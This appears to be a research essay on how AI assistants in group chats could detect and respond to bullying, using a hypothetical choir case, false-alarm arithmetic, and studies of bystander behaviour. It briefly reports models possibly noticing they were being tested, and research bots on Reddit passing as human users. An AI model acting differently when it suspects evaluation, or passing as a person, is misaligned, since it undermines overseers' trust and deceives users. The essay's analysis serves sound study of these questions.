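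WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. WhatsApp states that its assistant, Meta AI, is "on" only when someone messages it and sees none of the other messages in a group. The digital rights group EFF said a viral post was wrong to claim that Meta AI could read private chats unless users changed a setting. That setting, Advanced Chat Privacy, does stop members from tagging Meta AI in a chat. In September 2026 some users complained that tagging no longer worked in their groups, but WhatsApp had not confirmed any change and its help pages still listed the feature, according to The News International's *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (2026).

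Meta has also looked for ways to let AI work on encrypted chats. Its *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system for tasks such as summarising messages without giving Meta or WhatsApp access to them. The system is meant to be optional, and people should be able to keep their most sensitive chats out of it. Meta also plans a feature called Side Chat, announced in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, that would give one member private help with a chat, using the others' messages as context. The tenor could ask it whether Marcus has gone too far, but he would have to notice the clip first.

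Workplace assistants have more access. Claude Tag, a version of Anthropic's Claude for the messaging service Slack, used to judge each new message separately. Since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), it has looked at all the messages in a channel to decide whether to join in unprompted. It can reply, start a longer piece of work, add the message to work already under way, or say nothing. Someone must first add it to the channel, and any member can switch off its automatic responses. They are off by default in channels with guest accounts, according to Anthropic's *When Claude responds*.

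Slack's own assistant, Slackbot, can draw on whatever the person asking is allowed to see, but Slack describes it as waiting for that person to start the conversation. Once someone adds Copilot to a Microsoft Teams group chat, it appears in the list of participants and, according to Microsoft, responds to the group's prompts. When a member opens Copilot beside a chat, it uses the last 30 days of messages by default. Microsoft warns that it can't summarise images or shared files, so it might have Marcus's caption without the clip that makes the caption cruel. Discord's bots come from many developers, and *GroupGPT* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes them as mostly responding to preset commands or triggers.

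Claude Tag is the only one of these products still open to new groups that both reads along and speaks unprompted, and Anthropic designed it to be useful at work. Two of its features would cause trouble in the choir. First, Anthropic grades Claude's decisions partly on whether a person is better suited to respond. That is sensible for a software fault, but for an attack it comes close to diffusion of responsibility, because in a chat of nine people somebody else nearly always seems better suited. Second, Claude stops following a channel after repeatedly concluding that it has nothing to add, and resumes when someone mentions it. An assistant that keeps track of rehearsal dates would not be following the chat most of the time, and nobody would think to call on it for Marcus.

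GroupGPT, an experimental system, tries to protect privacy while still having access to every message. A small language model reads each message and chooses one of six actions: staying silent, giving emotional support, offering a suggestion, correcting a fact, adding background, or adjusting the tone, which includes resolving conflicts. A second small model rewrites identifying details in more general terms. The system sends the rewritten messages to a large model in the cloud, which composes the reply, only if the first model chooses an action other than silence. GroupGPT is designed to process the sensitive material on the user's device, so it can detect an attack before any of the conversation leaves the device. In the trial, 84% of users felt that the rewriting had removed most private information, and 88% felt that it had kept their meaning.

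### Why most alarms would be false

An assistant with access to a group chat has many messages to judge. *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built for a trial on Reddit. In tests, it caught 60% of insults and wrongly flagged 8% of harmless comments. If an assistant used this classifier on 1,000 messages, 20 of them insults, it would catch 12 of the insults and flag about 78 of the 980 harmless messages. Only 12 of the roughly 90 flags, or 13%, would be correct.

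The same classifier looked much better in testing, where 88% of its flags were right, because half of the test comments were insults. Insults are rarer in a group chat, and the rarer they are, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms, even if the classifier distinguishes insults from other messages just as well.

| Detector and chat | Insults caught | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
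|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit classifier, 20 insults in 1,000 messages | 12 | 78 | 13% |
| The same, but catching every insult | 20 | 78 | 20% |
| The same, but wrongly flagging only 1% | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| Reddit classifier, 2 insults in 1,000 messages | 1 | 80 | 1.5% |

Catching every insult barely raises the share of flags that are correct, while cutting false flags to 1% makes most flags correct. The last row is probably closest to a choir whose members get on well, though friendly teasing would add false flags.

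Some of this is unfair to Hemphill and colleagues, whose bot ran in 2019 and 2020 and had a second safeguard. It replied only if a comment also aimed an insulting word at "you", which must have reduced false alarms but can only have reduced the number of attacks it caught as well. Marcus used no insulting word when he suggested that a soprano mime at the concert, and the worst part of his message is two seconds of sound, so the bot would easily have missed it.

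Newer language models understand much more of what people mean, but the closest recent figures come from the GroupGPT tests, which cover every kind of intervention, from correcting facts to calming quarrels. Shen and colleagues collected conversations from nearly 50 real group chats, with every member's consent. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, marked where an assistant should speak, and three people checked and corrected the test examples. The researchers then tested whether various models could tell when to speak or stay silent.

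Human evaluators got 86% of these decisions right. Qwen-3-4B, the small model that GroupGPT uses, reached 83% after training on similar examples. Without such training, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 74% and GPT-4o 58%, slightly below random guessing. GPT-4o did badly because about two thirds of the test examples called for an intervention and it usually did not intervene. Shen and colleagues had deliberately favoured too much intervention over too little when they labelled the examples.

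Accuracy doesn't distinguish speaking out of turn from failing to speak. The published scores also include F1, which combines the share of interventions that were right with the share of needed interventions that the model made. Together, accuracy and F1 give a fairly close estimate of how often each error occurred. Qwen-3-4B must have responded to at least 94% of the moments that called for a response, but it also spoke at 40% or more of the moments that called for silence. GPT-4o responded less than half the time when a response was needed, and spoke 10% to 23% of the time when it should have stayed silent.

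If those rates held in a chat where 20 of 1,000 messages called for a response, Qwen-3-4B would speak more than 400 times, and about 5% of its responses would be warranted. For GPT-4o, the share would be at most 9%. These rates were not measured on insults, and both models are now old. But a system that comes close to human accuracy on a test can still speak far too often in a chat where a much smaller share of messages calls for a response.

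### How sure the assistant has to be

Whether a 13% chance of being right is good enough depends on what the assistant would do about it. Let p be the probability that the message is an attack, B the benefit of acting if it is, and C the cost of acting if it isn't. Silence counts as zero. Acting then brings B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile on average when

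p·B > (1 − p)·C

Adding p·C to both sides gives p·(B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the threshold, which rises with the harm a false alarm does and falls with the benefit of a justified response. The values in this table are invented.

| Response | Benefit if it is an attack (B) | Cost if it isn't (C) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private message asking Dana how she is | 5 | 1 | 17% |
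| Public message telling Marcus to take the clip down | 8 | 12 | 60% |

The public message has the greater benefit because it might stop the attack and would show the other members that someone objects. But if Dana was in on the joke, the assistant has accused Marcus in front of the whole choir and made Dana look like someone who needs defending. A mistaken private message would only puzzle her briefly. Even a warranted one can hurt, though, since kind messages made one woman in the British focus groups feel worse.

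With these numbers, a single flag from the Reddit classifier justifies neither response, since 13% is below both thresholds. The assistant should look for more evidence, which has no social downside for the group if the assistant already has permission to read the chat.

A response that passes its threshold is better than silence, but another response may be better still. At p = 70%, both the private and public messages pass, with average values of 3.2 (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 1) and 2.0 (0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 12) respectively. The public message is better only when p is above about 79%.

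B and C are both hard to measure, and C probably grows with every false alarm, because members who have seen the assistant misjudge a joke will take its next warning less seriously. GroupGPT's preference for too much intervention amounts to assuming that C is small. That may be right for an unwanted fact about train times. Shen and colleagues allow the model that writes the reply to hold back, and an assistant that rebukes people would need to use that option.

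### What a single message leaves out

To judge whether a message is an attack, an assistant usually needs evidence from outside the message. Researchers commonly define bullying as deliberate, repeated harm by someone with more power than the target, and an assistant can rarely establish either the repetition or the difference in power from a single message.

The odds that one of the classifier's flags is right are 12 to 78. Suppose Dana usually answers within minutes but has gone quiet, and that this is three times as common after an attack as after a harmless joke. The odds rise to 36 to 78, a probability of about 32%, which is enough for a private message. Suppose also that Marcus has mocked her singing before and she asked him to stop, and that such a history is five times as common in real attacks as in false alarms. The odds become 180 to 78, or 70%. Both multipliers are invented, and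 multiplying them assumes that the two clues are independent, which they may not be. If Dana goes quiet whenever Marcus mocks her, the assistant is partly counting the same evidence twice.

An attack is also less likely if Dana and Marcus have sent each other embarrassing recordings for years, because the clip is then probably part of the same joke. If Marcus decides who sings the solos, Dana has a reason to answer with a laughing emoji whatever she feels, so the emoji is weaker evidence of her feelings than it would be between equals. Her silence would also be ambiguous, because she may be at work.

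Anthropic's change to Claude Tag is a commercial test of how much context helps. In its example, one engineer has a theory about a software fault and another posts evidence for it. The two messages call for a response only when read together. Anthropic says the change made Claude Tag roughly 30% better at deciding when to respond, though this is the company's own figure and concerns useful contributions at work. Context also mattered to GroupGPT's users, whose average rating fell from 4.57 to 3.93 out of 5 when the model that writes the replies received 20 messages of history instead of 50.

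The part of GroupGPT that decides whether to speak always works from the latest 20 messages. Shen and colleagues estimate that an active online group produces about 1,500 messages a day, so 20 messages cover about 20 minutes on average. That is enough to connect the caption, the clip and the laughter, but it leaves out what Marcus did last month. Remembering that would require a record of how each member treats the others, which many groups would find more intrusive than an assistant that reads their messages and then forgets them.

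### Warnings before the attack

Some researchers have tried to predict attacks from the way a conversation is going. An early tool was ConvoWizard, a browser extension that Cornell University researchers tested with Reddit debaters in 2022. It warned users when a discussion seemed to be getting tense and showed how a reply they were drafting might affect it. The user decided what to do, so a false alarm meant only that one person reread a draft. In 2025, members of the same group proposed that tests of such forecasts should also measure how well a model revises its prediction as the conversation develops. This ability would matter in a group chat, where people often snap at each other and then make up without help.

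When the assistant acts on a forecast of an attack, its response should do little harm if the forecast is wrong. Before an attack, p is bound to be lower than afterwards, and a public rebuke would accuse Marcus of something he hasn't done. Asking about the sheet music is almost harmless and might prevent the whole episode. But if the assistant changes the subject and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether it prevented one, so it can't easily learn from its forecasts once it starts acting on them.

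### How models respond when they witness abuse

An assistant can recognise an attack and still do nothing. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) compared Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in situations where another AI agent was in difficulty. The researchers are employees or fellows of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

In the experiment most similar to the choir case, the model managed a second AI agent that was writing code. After the agent submitted its work, a reviewer posted hostile comments about the agent. The managing model could comfort the agent or file a complaint about the reviewer. Claude offered comfort most often, followed by Gemini and Kimi, and Grok almost never did. Gemini told one agent, "your work tonight is literally saving our release." No model filed a complaint in more than 10% of its trials, so even the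 models that comforted the agent rarely reported the attacker to anyone who could act.

Models responded very differently depending on the role researchers gave them. Claude, Gemini and GPT offered support in 43% of cases when they were managing an agent under attack. In another experiment, where they were working on their own task and saw a fellow agent post that it was struggling with a mathematical proof, they did so in 14%. Cassel and colleagues suggest that managing an agent may create a sense of responsibility for it, but the situations also differed in other ways, including that only the managed agent had been abused. If this explanation is right, an assistant added to keep track of dates may behave like a colleague with no particular duty to Dana. Instructing it to look after the group could then change its behavior more than making it better at detecting attacks.

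Grok hardly ever comforted anyone, but when its job was to monitor conversations, it was the most likely model to step in when an agent expressed distress. A ranking of models in one role therefore doesn't carry over to another. A group that wants an assistant to interrupt attacks might choose a different model from a group that wants it to be kind to the target afterwards.

Cassel and colleagues also varied the downside of intervening (C). They had Claude monitor a conversation in which one agent used harsh language towards another, and told it how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it stepped in. In three of the six conversations tested, Claude always intervened when the number was below three and did so less often as the number rose towards 200, as the threshold rule predicts when C increases. The number made no difference in the other three.

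The target's own words had a stronger effect. Claude had to choose between continuing its own task and helping a struggling agent, whose message the researchers wrote in five versions ranging from no distress to extreme distress. Claude kept working when the agent showed moderate distress or less, and almost always helped when the distress was high. The Hungarian pupils also said they would respond mainly to visible distress. Relying on visible distress works badly for Dana, who has gone quiet.

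These experiments can't show how the models would treat a person. A model might do more for Dana than for a piece of software, or be more reluctant to interfere between two people it is supposed to serve. The models may also have suspected they were being tested, although they mentioned this in under 1% of transcripts. Most of the experiments involved only one other agent, whereas the choir's assistant would be judging Marcus's clip in front of eight other people.

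## How an AI's presence changes what the human members do

Taking responsibility is the third of the five steps, and probably where most human bystanders stop. A person takes this step by feeling responsible for Dana, while an AI assistant becomes responsible when its developer or the group decides that it should respond to attacks. The choir never decided that, and one member added the assistant only to keep track of rehearsal dates. But the others know it is there, and some may expect it to deal with Marcus so that they don't have to.

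### The three inhibitors in a machine

Evaluation apprehension seems the easiest to rule out for the assistant, because Marcus can't hit it, end a friendship with it or make Thursday's rehearsal awkward for it. In Ng and Clifton's model, a witness who can't be harmed by condemnation should act unless disapproval is certain.

However, condemning the clip can harm the company that sells the assistant. Marcus may complain that a rehearsal planner told him off, or the choir may remove it. If the assistant ignores the clip, Dana is unlikely to complain that a calendar tool failed to defend her. A company that learns mostly from complaints would therefore make its assistants too quiet. If this guess about incentives is right, fear of disapproval still discourages intervention, but it affects the designer instead of the witness.

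An assistant has no guilt to share with the other witnesses, but its design can still produce diffusion of responsibility, as Claude Tag's preference for leaving matters to better-suited people shows. The choir's assistant can't see private messages between members, so it can't tell whether the tenor has already written to Dana. If it assumes somebody has, it makes the same mistake as a student in Darley and Latané's intercom experiment who assumed another participant had already helped.

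Pluralistic ignorance is the inhibitor most likely to affect an assistant directly, because an assistant judges a message partly by how people react to it. Suppose it initially estimates a 32% chance that Marcus's clip is an attack. Under the invented values used earlier, that is above the 17% threshold for sending Dana a private message. However, the five other members have stayed silent. If each silence is 1.2 times as common after a harmless joke as after an attack, and the assistant treats the five as independent, it divides the odds of an attack by 1.2 five times. The probability falls to 16%, so the assistant stays silent too.

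The five silences aren't independent, since each member can see that the others have written nothing. If the assistant counted them as one piece of evidence, the probability would be 28% and it would still write to Dana. Even that may give silence too much weight, because about 99.7% of the people online in the QQ groups said nothing, even though every incident was a scripted attack.

### One more witness

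The assistant may also change what the five silent members do. Suppose that without an assistant, each of them would help Dana with a probability of 15%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%. Now suppose that the assistant's presence lowers each person's probability to 10%. The chance that a person helps drops to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the assistant itself responds with probability a, the chance that Dana gets help from anyone is

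1 − (1 − a) × 0.9⁵

| Situation | Chance that a person helps | Chance that anyone helps, including the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 56% | 56% |
| Assistant responds to 80% of attacks | 41% | 88% |
| Assistant responds to 10% of attacks | 41% | 47% |

With these invented numbers, the assistant has to respond to at least a quarter of attacks to make up for the help it displaces. Dana is worst off with an assistant that the others rely on but that rarely acts. Even in the middle row, she is less likely to hear from a person, and she may care more about that than about a message from software.

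The main question is whether members hold back when an AI is present, and by how much. The closest experiment is on flagging, in which users report a comment to the platform. In *Do You Care Who Flagged This Post?*, Bhandari, Ozanne and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered two-day experiment on a realistic simulation of a social network. Participants saw harassing comments, some clear-cut and some ambiguous, that appeared to have been flagged already. Depending on the group, the site attributed the flag to other users, to an automated system or to nobody in particular. Participants later saw another harassing comment that nobody had dealt with.

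Participants who had seen flags from an identified source were less likely to flag the new comment than those who had seen flags from an unidentified one. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that participants thought their own efforts were dispensable once they knew who was doing the work. Seeing flags from other users rather than from the AI also affected participants' flagging indirectly, by changing what they took to be normal behaviour on the site. An AI may therefore take over the work, as other users do, without showing that people in the community object.

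The experiment simulated a public platform, and its results don't fill in the table above. All the participants saw comments that somebody had already flagged, so the experiment compares a named moderator with an unnamed one and can't show what people would have done without any moderator. Flagging is also private and takes a click or two. A choir member who writes to Marcus risks a quarrel and so has more reason to leave it to somebody else, although knowing Dana is a reason to step in.

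A companion paper by the same team, *Shall AI moderators be made visible?* (Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues, 2022), examined how people judged the moderators. According to Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment*, people trusted an AI about as much as other moderators when a comment was clearly harassing, but doubted it more when the comment was ambiguous. Marcus's clip could pass for a joke, so if the assistant objected to it, members might doubt the objection and still leave the matter to the assistant.

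### A partner that can press the button

A more basic way to test whether a machine's presence weakens a person's sense of responsibility is to measure their sense of agency, the feeling of being the cause of what happens. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) asked people to stop a growing circle on a screen by pressing a key. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but if they waited too long it turned red and they lost the most. Sometimes they played alone and sometimes with "Bobby", an artificial partner shown as a smiling face, which could also stop the circle. After each round they rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100.

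In the first experiment, the 123 people analyzed rated their control at 69 on average when playing alone and 63 when playing with Bobby. The second, with 102 people, added rounds in which Bobby could watch but not act. People rated their control at 72 alone, 70 when Bobby only watched and 62 when Bobby could step in. The small difference between playing alone and being watched could easily be chance, so the drop came from Bobby's ability to act rather than its presence alone.

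People also pressed the key less often with Bobby, in 68% of rounds compared with 82% alone in the first experiment. This drop doesn't show that anybody held back and left the work to Bobby, because Bobby's own moves could account for it. Le and colleagues had programmed Bobby to act in 30% of rounds, once the circle was large. If Bobby had always pressed the key first in those rounds, people playing exactly as they did alone would have pressed it in about 58% of all rounds, less than the 68% observed.

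A less direct measure suggested the opposite. People tend to underestimate the time between their own action and its effect, and many psychologists treat this as a sign of an unconscious sense of agency. In both experiments, people underestimated the interval more when Bobby could act than when they played alone, though the evidence for this difference was weak. Le and colleagues propose that people keep closer track of their own actions when they could confuse them with someone else's. Psychologists disagree about whether the illusion measures agency or just the perception of cause and effect. For the choir, the conscious rating matters more, because members deciding whether to help Dana will ask themselves whether it is up to them.

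The title of Dolan's (2026) news report, *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, goes further than the experiments, in which nobody needed help and only points were at stake. The researchers told Dolan they had presented Bobby as a partner who would feel "sad" if nobody stopped the circle, which may have encouraged people to treat it as more than a program. However, the effect did not differ for people who generally attribute human qualities to machines.

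Le and colleagues did not include a human partner for comparison, but *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a thesis from the University of East Anglia, reports three experiments that did. Participants believed they were working with a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer, and reported less control with any of them than alone. Le and colleagues also describe earlier research by Ciardo and colleagues, in which a robot reduced people's sense of control but a mechanical pump did not. Perhaps a partner has this effect only if it seems capable of choosing when to act. If so, group members might expect nothing of a bot that posts the rehearsal date every Monday, but more of an assistant that joins in when it has something to add.

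### Following other members or leaving it to an administrator

If an assistant objects to the clip, members could take it as an example to follow or as a sign that somebody official is dealing with Marcus. *Defending Others Online* (Costello, Hawdon and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 958 Americans aged 18 to 26 in May 2018 about similar situations on social networking sites. Respondents reported how often they told people who were being mean or offensive to stop, how often they defended the person or group under attack, and how often they saw other users do these things. They also reported how often they saw site administrators delete comments or otherwise stop the behaviour.

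People who saw other users defend targets were much more likely to do it themselves. Each step up the four-point scale of how often they saw it went with 2.8 times the odds of reporting a higher level of defending. Seeing administrators act had no detectable relationship with defending (an odds ratio of 1.08, where 1 means no relationship). This result didn't support Costello and colleagues' expectation that people would defend others less when authorities were active, which they based on the theory that people step in themselves when official control is weak.

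Costello and colleagues conclude that defending others is contagious, but the survey can't establish this because it asked people about everything at one time. People who defend others may choose friends who do the same, or may be quicker to notice it. The questions about respondents' own behaviour and other users' behaviour were also worded almost identically, so a tendency to answer "frequently" would produce a correlation between them. The lack of a correlation with administrators' actions is more informative, because the same tendency should have produced a positive one there too. Official action may have no influence on members, or it may encourage some and discourage others about equally.

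An assistant in a group chat posts messages like any other member, but a company built it, and people may assume that it enforces that company's rules. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiment, flags from an AI did not affect participants' sense of what was normal in the same way as flags from other users. If that holds in a group chat, members are more likely to join in when a person is the first to object than when an AI is.

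### Four reactions to Civilbot

In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how Civilbot, a bot they designed to reply to hateful posts, affects onlookers. They analysed responses from 52 people aged 18 to 27, recruited through the Chinese messaging service WeChat. They chose people who were interested in sensitive topics and opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet about it, so the participants represent the silent choir members better than a random sample would.

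The researchers built an imitation of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Each participant picked eight questions from 27 and read a few neutral answers to each, followed by a hateful one about a group such as women, nurses or Koreans. After a short questionnaire, a reply from Civilbot appeared, labelled as coming from the platform. Participants could like it or write a comment before answering a second questionnaire. GPT-5 had written the replies in eight styles, which varied in whether they used questions or statements, took a friendly or a sharp tone, and appealed to reasons or to feelings. Every participant saw all eight styles.

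On average, participants rated Civilbot's credibility at 3.33 out of 5 and the strength of its reasons at 2.84. Many found the arguments formulaic or irrelevant. Replies that gave reasons did better on both quality and participants' acceptance than replies that appealed to feelings. Some participants, including one who said "It's just typing words," found it absurd for a bot to declare that it stood with somebody.

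The style of Civilbot's reply made no significant difference to participants' confidence in opposing hate speech or their willingness to join the discussion, whether it asked questions or made statements, was friendly or sharp, or appealed to reasons or feelings. Wang and colleagues credit a friendly tone with raising both, based on average scores and interviews, but their test of tone doesn't support this (p = 0.198). Across all styles, confidence and willingness rose only slightly after participants read the reply. The study had no comparison group that saw a person's reply or no reply at all, so the rise may have other causes. The ratings also measure what participants felt ready to do, and earlier research on chats gives good reason to doubt that they would do it.

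The interviews are more useful because they show how the average could hide opposite reactions. Wang and colleagues describe four reactions, which depend on how well the bot did and what the participant then wanted to do.

| | Participant wants to join in | Participant stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Civilbot does well | Guidance: its reply offers a starting point | Substitution: it has already said what needed saying |
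| Civilbot does badly | Correction: somebody has to put it right | Discouragement: if it can't manage this, how could I? |

One participant said they found guidance in Civilbot's reply to a post about Koreans. It reminded them not to generalise, and they then thought of examples to use in a comment. People who opposed the post but feared an argument welcomed the bot's reply as a substitute for their own. One said, "I don't want to be the pioneer or opinion leader," and preferred to like the bot's reply and hope that thousands of others would too.

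When Civilbot did badly, participants' reactions seem to have depended mostly on their confidence. One who had watched it fail to answer a post about Asian Americans said, "AI knows this topic better than me, yet it performs poorly", and no longer knew what to do. Another wanted to write a comment because Civilbot had "missed the point". Wang and colleagues think that a weak reply encourages people who know the topic or write well to respond themselves, while less confident people take it as proof that the task is hard.

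When the assistant objects in place of the human members, the target can still get some support from them. Someone who adds a like to the assistant's reply takes a side in public, at less risk than by writing. In the choir, Dana and Marcus would learn more from five thumbs-up reactions under the assistant's message than from the message itself, because the reactions would come from people who sing with both of them. If nobody reacted, Dana would see that only the software had objected.

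Other parts of the study are harder to apply to the choir. Civilbot answered claims about groups of people in front of strangers, and participants wanted facts and better arguments from it. Marcus hasn't made a claim that statistics could refute. A member also doesn't need to know much about a topic to tell Marcus he is being unkind, so discouragement may matter less in a private chat. Fear of a quarrel, which lay behind much of the substitution, probably matters more.

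### What AI participants do to ordinary conversation

An assistant also affects a group when nobody is attacking anybody. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), Chakraborty, You and Banerjee report an experiment from November 2026 in which 221 students used made-up names to discuss Thanksgiving memories in nine threads over four days. Three threads had only human participants, three had generic AI agents, and three had agents with personas based on real Reddit users. After every two human comments, one of four agents got a chance to reply. All the students knew that AI might take part, but the researchers didn't label the agents.

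| | No AI | Generic AI | AI with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who posted and got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other people, per person | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Replies to AI agents, per person | none | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| "Felt heard", from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

Far fewer people went without an answer when AI agents were present. With generic agents, people wrote more replies in total but fewer to each other. Chakraborty and colleagues link this to the agents' style. 68% of the generic agents' comments contained a question, and people tend to reply to the agent that asked. The agents with personas asked fewer questions and told more stories about themselves, and people kept answering each other at about the usual rate.

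There were about 35 human replies among the 73 people without AI and 26 among the 74 with generic AI, in three threads each. The difference of about nine replies is small enough that one lively thread could produce it. The students with generic agents felt more heard than those without AI, although other people had answered them less.

Dana might welcome a reply from the assistant if nobody else has written. But if the assistant then asks her one question after another, the two of them may end up talking while the other members look on. Giving the assistant a persona isn't a good way around this in a choir, because an agent that comforted Dana with stories of its own stage fright would be inventing them in front of people who know it is software.

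The experiment provides little evidence about whether people leave work to an AI, because the students couldn't tell whether they were talking to one. In the threads without AI, 61% thought somebody was an AI, almost as many as in the threads with AI. The experiment also involved no harassment, and the students didn't know who the others were. This last limitation is common. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), a review of research on AI agents in groups, finds that none of the studies put a personalised agent into conversations among people who already had relationships with each other.

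### Telling members what the assistant will do

The experiments with Bobby suggest that people adjust to what they believe a partner can do, so the choir's members should know what the assistant does about attacks. If it does nothing, it could post this when it joins: "I keep track of rehearsal dates. I don't look out for bullying, so please don't leave that to me." If the group wants it to respond, the message has to include its limits: "If I think someone is being mocked, I may write to them privately. I'll miss some cases, and I can't delete anything."

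Openness about the assistant's role may lead members to do less, as people in Bhandari and colleagues' experiment did once they knew who had flagged a comment. But the assistant can't keep the source vague in a chat where every message carries a name, and doing so would be a poor way to treat members who share their conversations with it. Stating the assistant's limits is meant to keep the benefit of openness without encouraging members to rely on the assistant too much. Researchers would have to test whether this works, because members may remember that the assistant responds to bullying but forget that it misses some.

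The wording of each message matters for the same reason. If the assistant writes "I've spoken to Marcus about the clip", it tells everybody else that they can go back to what they were doing. It could instead write privately to the tenor: "Dana hasn't posted since Marcus shared the clip. You know them both. Could you ask her how she is?" This gives one person a task he is better placed to do than the assistant. In Markey's early study of chat groups, people who asked a particular participant for help got it faster. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026), a paper on AI agents in group discussions, cites earlier research in which private prompts to individuals worked better than public ones and people liked them more. It also cites findings that a very prominent agent can make people feel less needed.

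A public message can also leave room for members to act. The assistant might write, "I can't tell whether Dana is happy for this clip to be here. Does anyone know?" By admitting what it doesn't know, it invites the kind of correction that some of Civilbot's onlookers wanted to make, without having to get something wrong first. The question also ends the silence that each member may be reading as approval. But it draws the whole choir's attention to Dana, and because it is addressed to everyone, each person can easily leave it to the others. After asking, the assistant should wait long enough for somebody to answer.

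## Speaking to the attacker, in the chat or in private

If nobody answers the assistant's question about the clip, the assistant can ask Marcus to take it down, either in front of the whole choir or in a private message. This is the direct tactic, which people in the earlier studies often avoided in public because they feared a quarrel. Researchers have used software to send both kinds of message, mostly on Reddit, a site divided into forums called subreddits, where people generally know each other only by username.

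### One reply to an insult

The largest experiment is the Reddit trial for which Hemphill and colleagues built their insult classifier. From November 2019 to April 2020, their software read new comments from across the site. The first time it detected someone posting a personal insult, it randomly assigned that person to receive a reply or to a control group. It picked each reply at random from 35 that the researchers had written, and nobody received more than one. It assigned 2,955 people to receive a reply. The main comparison covers 2,708 people who received one and 21,048 who did not.

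The bots passed as people. Reddit had suggested their usernames, and team members posted ordinary comments from the accounts, such as advice on buying a tablet, more often than the software replied to insults. The bots stayed out of subreddits that forbade them. They also avoided those about mental health, sports, gaming and men's rights, where the team had noticed so much hostility and accepted teasing in a pilot study that they thought bots would be unwelcome. The trial therefore left out some of the places where people insult each other for fun, as friends in a group chat do.

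According to the paper's abstract, automated replies can reduce the rate of insults, but its tables show that the replies made no difference to whether people insulted anyone in the following week (an odds ratio of 1.013).

The effect on the number of insults depended on how people had behaved before. Let x be the percentage of a person's comments in the previous month that were insults. In the model that Hemphill and colleagues fitted, a reply multiplies the expected number of insults in the following week by

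1.064 × 0.987^x

For somebody with no earlier insults, x is 0 and the reply raises the number by 6.4%. Each percentage point of earlier insults then lowers the result by 1.3%. The two effects cancel out when 1.064 × 0.987^x = 1, which gives

x = ln 1.064 / −ln 0.987 ≈ 0.0620 / 0.0131 ≈ 4.7

A reply therefore reduced insults only from people who had been insulting someone in more than about one comment in 21.

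| Share of earlier comments that were insults | Effect of a reply on the number of insults |
|---|---|
| 0% | +6.4% |
| 2% | +3.7% |
| 4.7% | None |
| 10% | −6.7% |
| 20% | −18.1% |

The calculation assumes that x is in percentage points, not a fraction between 0 and 1. Another of the trial's models supports this assumption. For people in the control group, it predicts a later insult rate of 0.413% plus 0.251 times x. If x were a fraction, the model would predict that someone whose every comment had been an insult would drop to 0.7% within a week, which is absurd. If x is in percentage points, the prediction is 25.5%.

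These effects are small. People in the control group posted an average of 1.14 insults during the week, so a 6.4% increase would be about seven extra insults per 100 people. If Marcus mocks someone in one of every hundred messages, he falls in the range where replies did slight harm. But an effect this small among strangers is a poor reason to expect a reply to make him worse.

The replies did not lower the share of comments that were insults either. For people whose earlier share was 10%, the model predicts 3.2% with a reply and 2.9% without one. Hemphill and colleagues suggest that frequent insulters may have posted less after a reply, which would explain how their insults could fall in number but rise as a share of their comments. But the researchers found no difference between the groups in the total number of comments.

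The drop from 10% to 2.9% without any reply is much larger than any effect the bots had. People tend to behave better after a period of unusually bad conduct, whether or not anybody objects. If the assistant rebukes Marcus and he is polite for the next week, that is very weak evidence that the rebuke worked.

The trial also used the same imperfect classifier to select whom to answer and to count later insults, so some replies went to people who had insulted nobody, and some later insults went uncounted. The control group received no reply, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a reply's content from the effect of getting any reply.

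### Praise, rebuke, apology and memes

Hemphill and colleagues wrote their replies in seven styles, most of them from research on managing conflict in organisations. The percentages below, calculated from their coefficients, show how each style changed the number of insults from people who had insulted someone in 2% of their earlier comments and from people who had done so in 10%. The last column shows whether insults then made up a larger or smaller share of the 10% group's comments.

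| Style | Example | Number of insults, earlier rate 2% | Number of insults, earlier rate 10% | Share of comments, earlier rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciate | "I love this sub when we stay friendly." | +19% | −22% | Smaller |
| Confront | "Why so many insults?" | +2% | −22% | Larger |
| Apologise | "I'm sorry this conversation got so dark" | No clear effect | No clear effect | Larger |
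| Meme | A picture calling for respect or calm | +3% | +21% | Smaller |
| Compromise | "I get what you're saying. Let's try to stay calm though." | −11% | −8% | Larger |
| Smooth | "Whoo, this got intense! Everyone alright?" | +33% | +33% | Smaller |
| Avoid | "Yikes, this is too much. Watch out people." | No clear effect | No clear effect | Smaller |

Hemphill and colleagues recommend appreciation because it was the only style that reduced both the number and the share of insults, though it did so only among frequent insulters. People who rarely insulted anyone posted more insults after an appreciative reply, and there was weak evidence that appreciation raised the odds of insulting anyone at all. People with an earlier insult rate below about 10% posted fewer insults after confrontation than after appreciation, but confrontation increased the share of insults among frequent insulters.

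The paper's text and tables are also inconsistent. The text reports no significant effect of compromise or smoothing on the number of insults, but in the table, compromise reduced the number by about 12% and smoothing raised it by about 33% (both p < 0.01). Compromise is the only style with fewer insults in both middle columns, yet the researchers advise moderators against it because frequent insulters posted a larger share of insults after receiving it.

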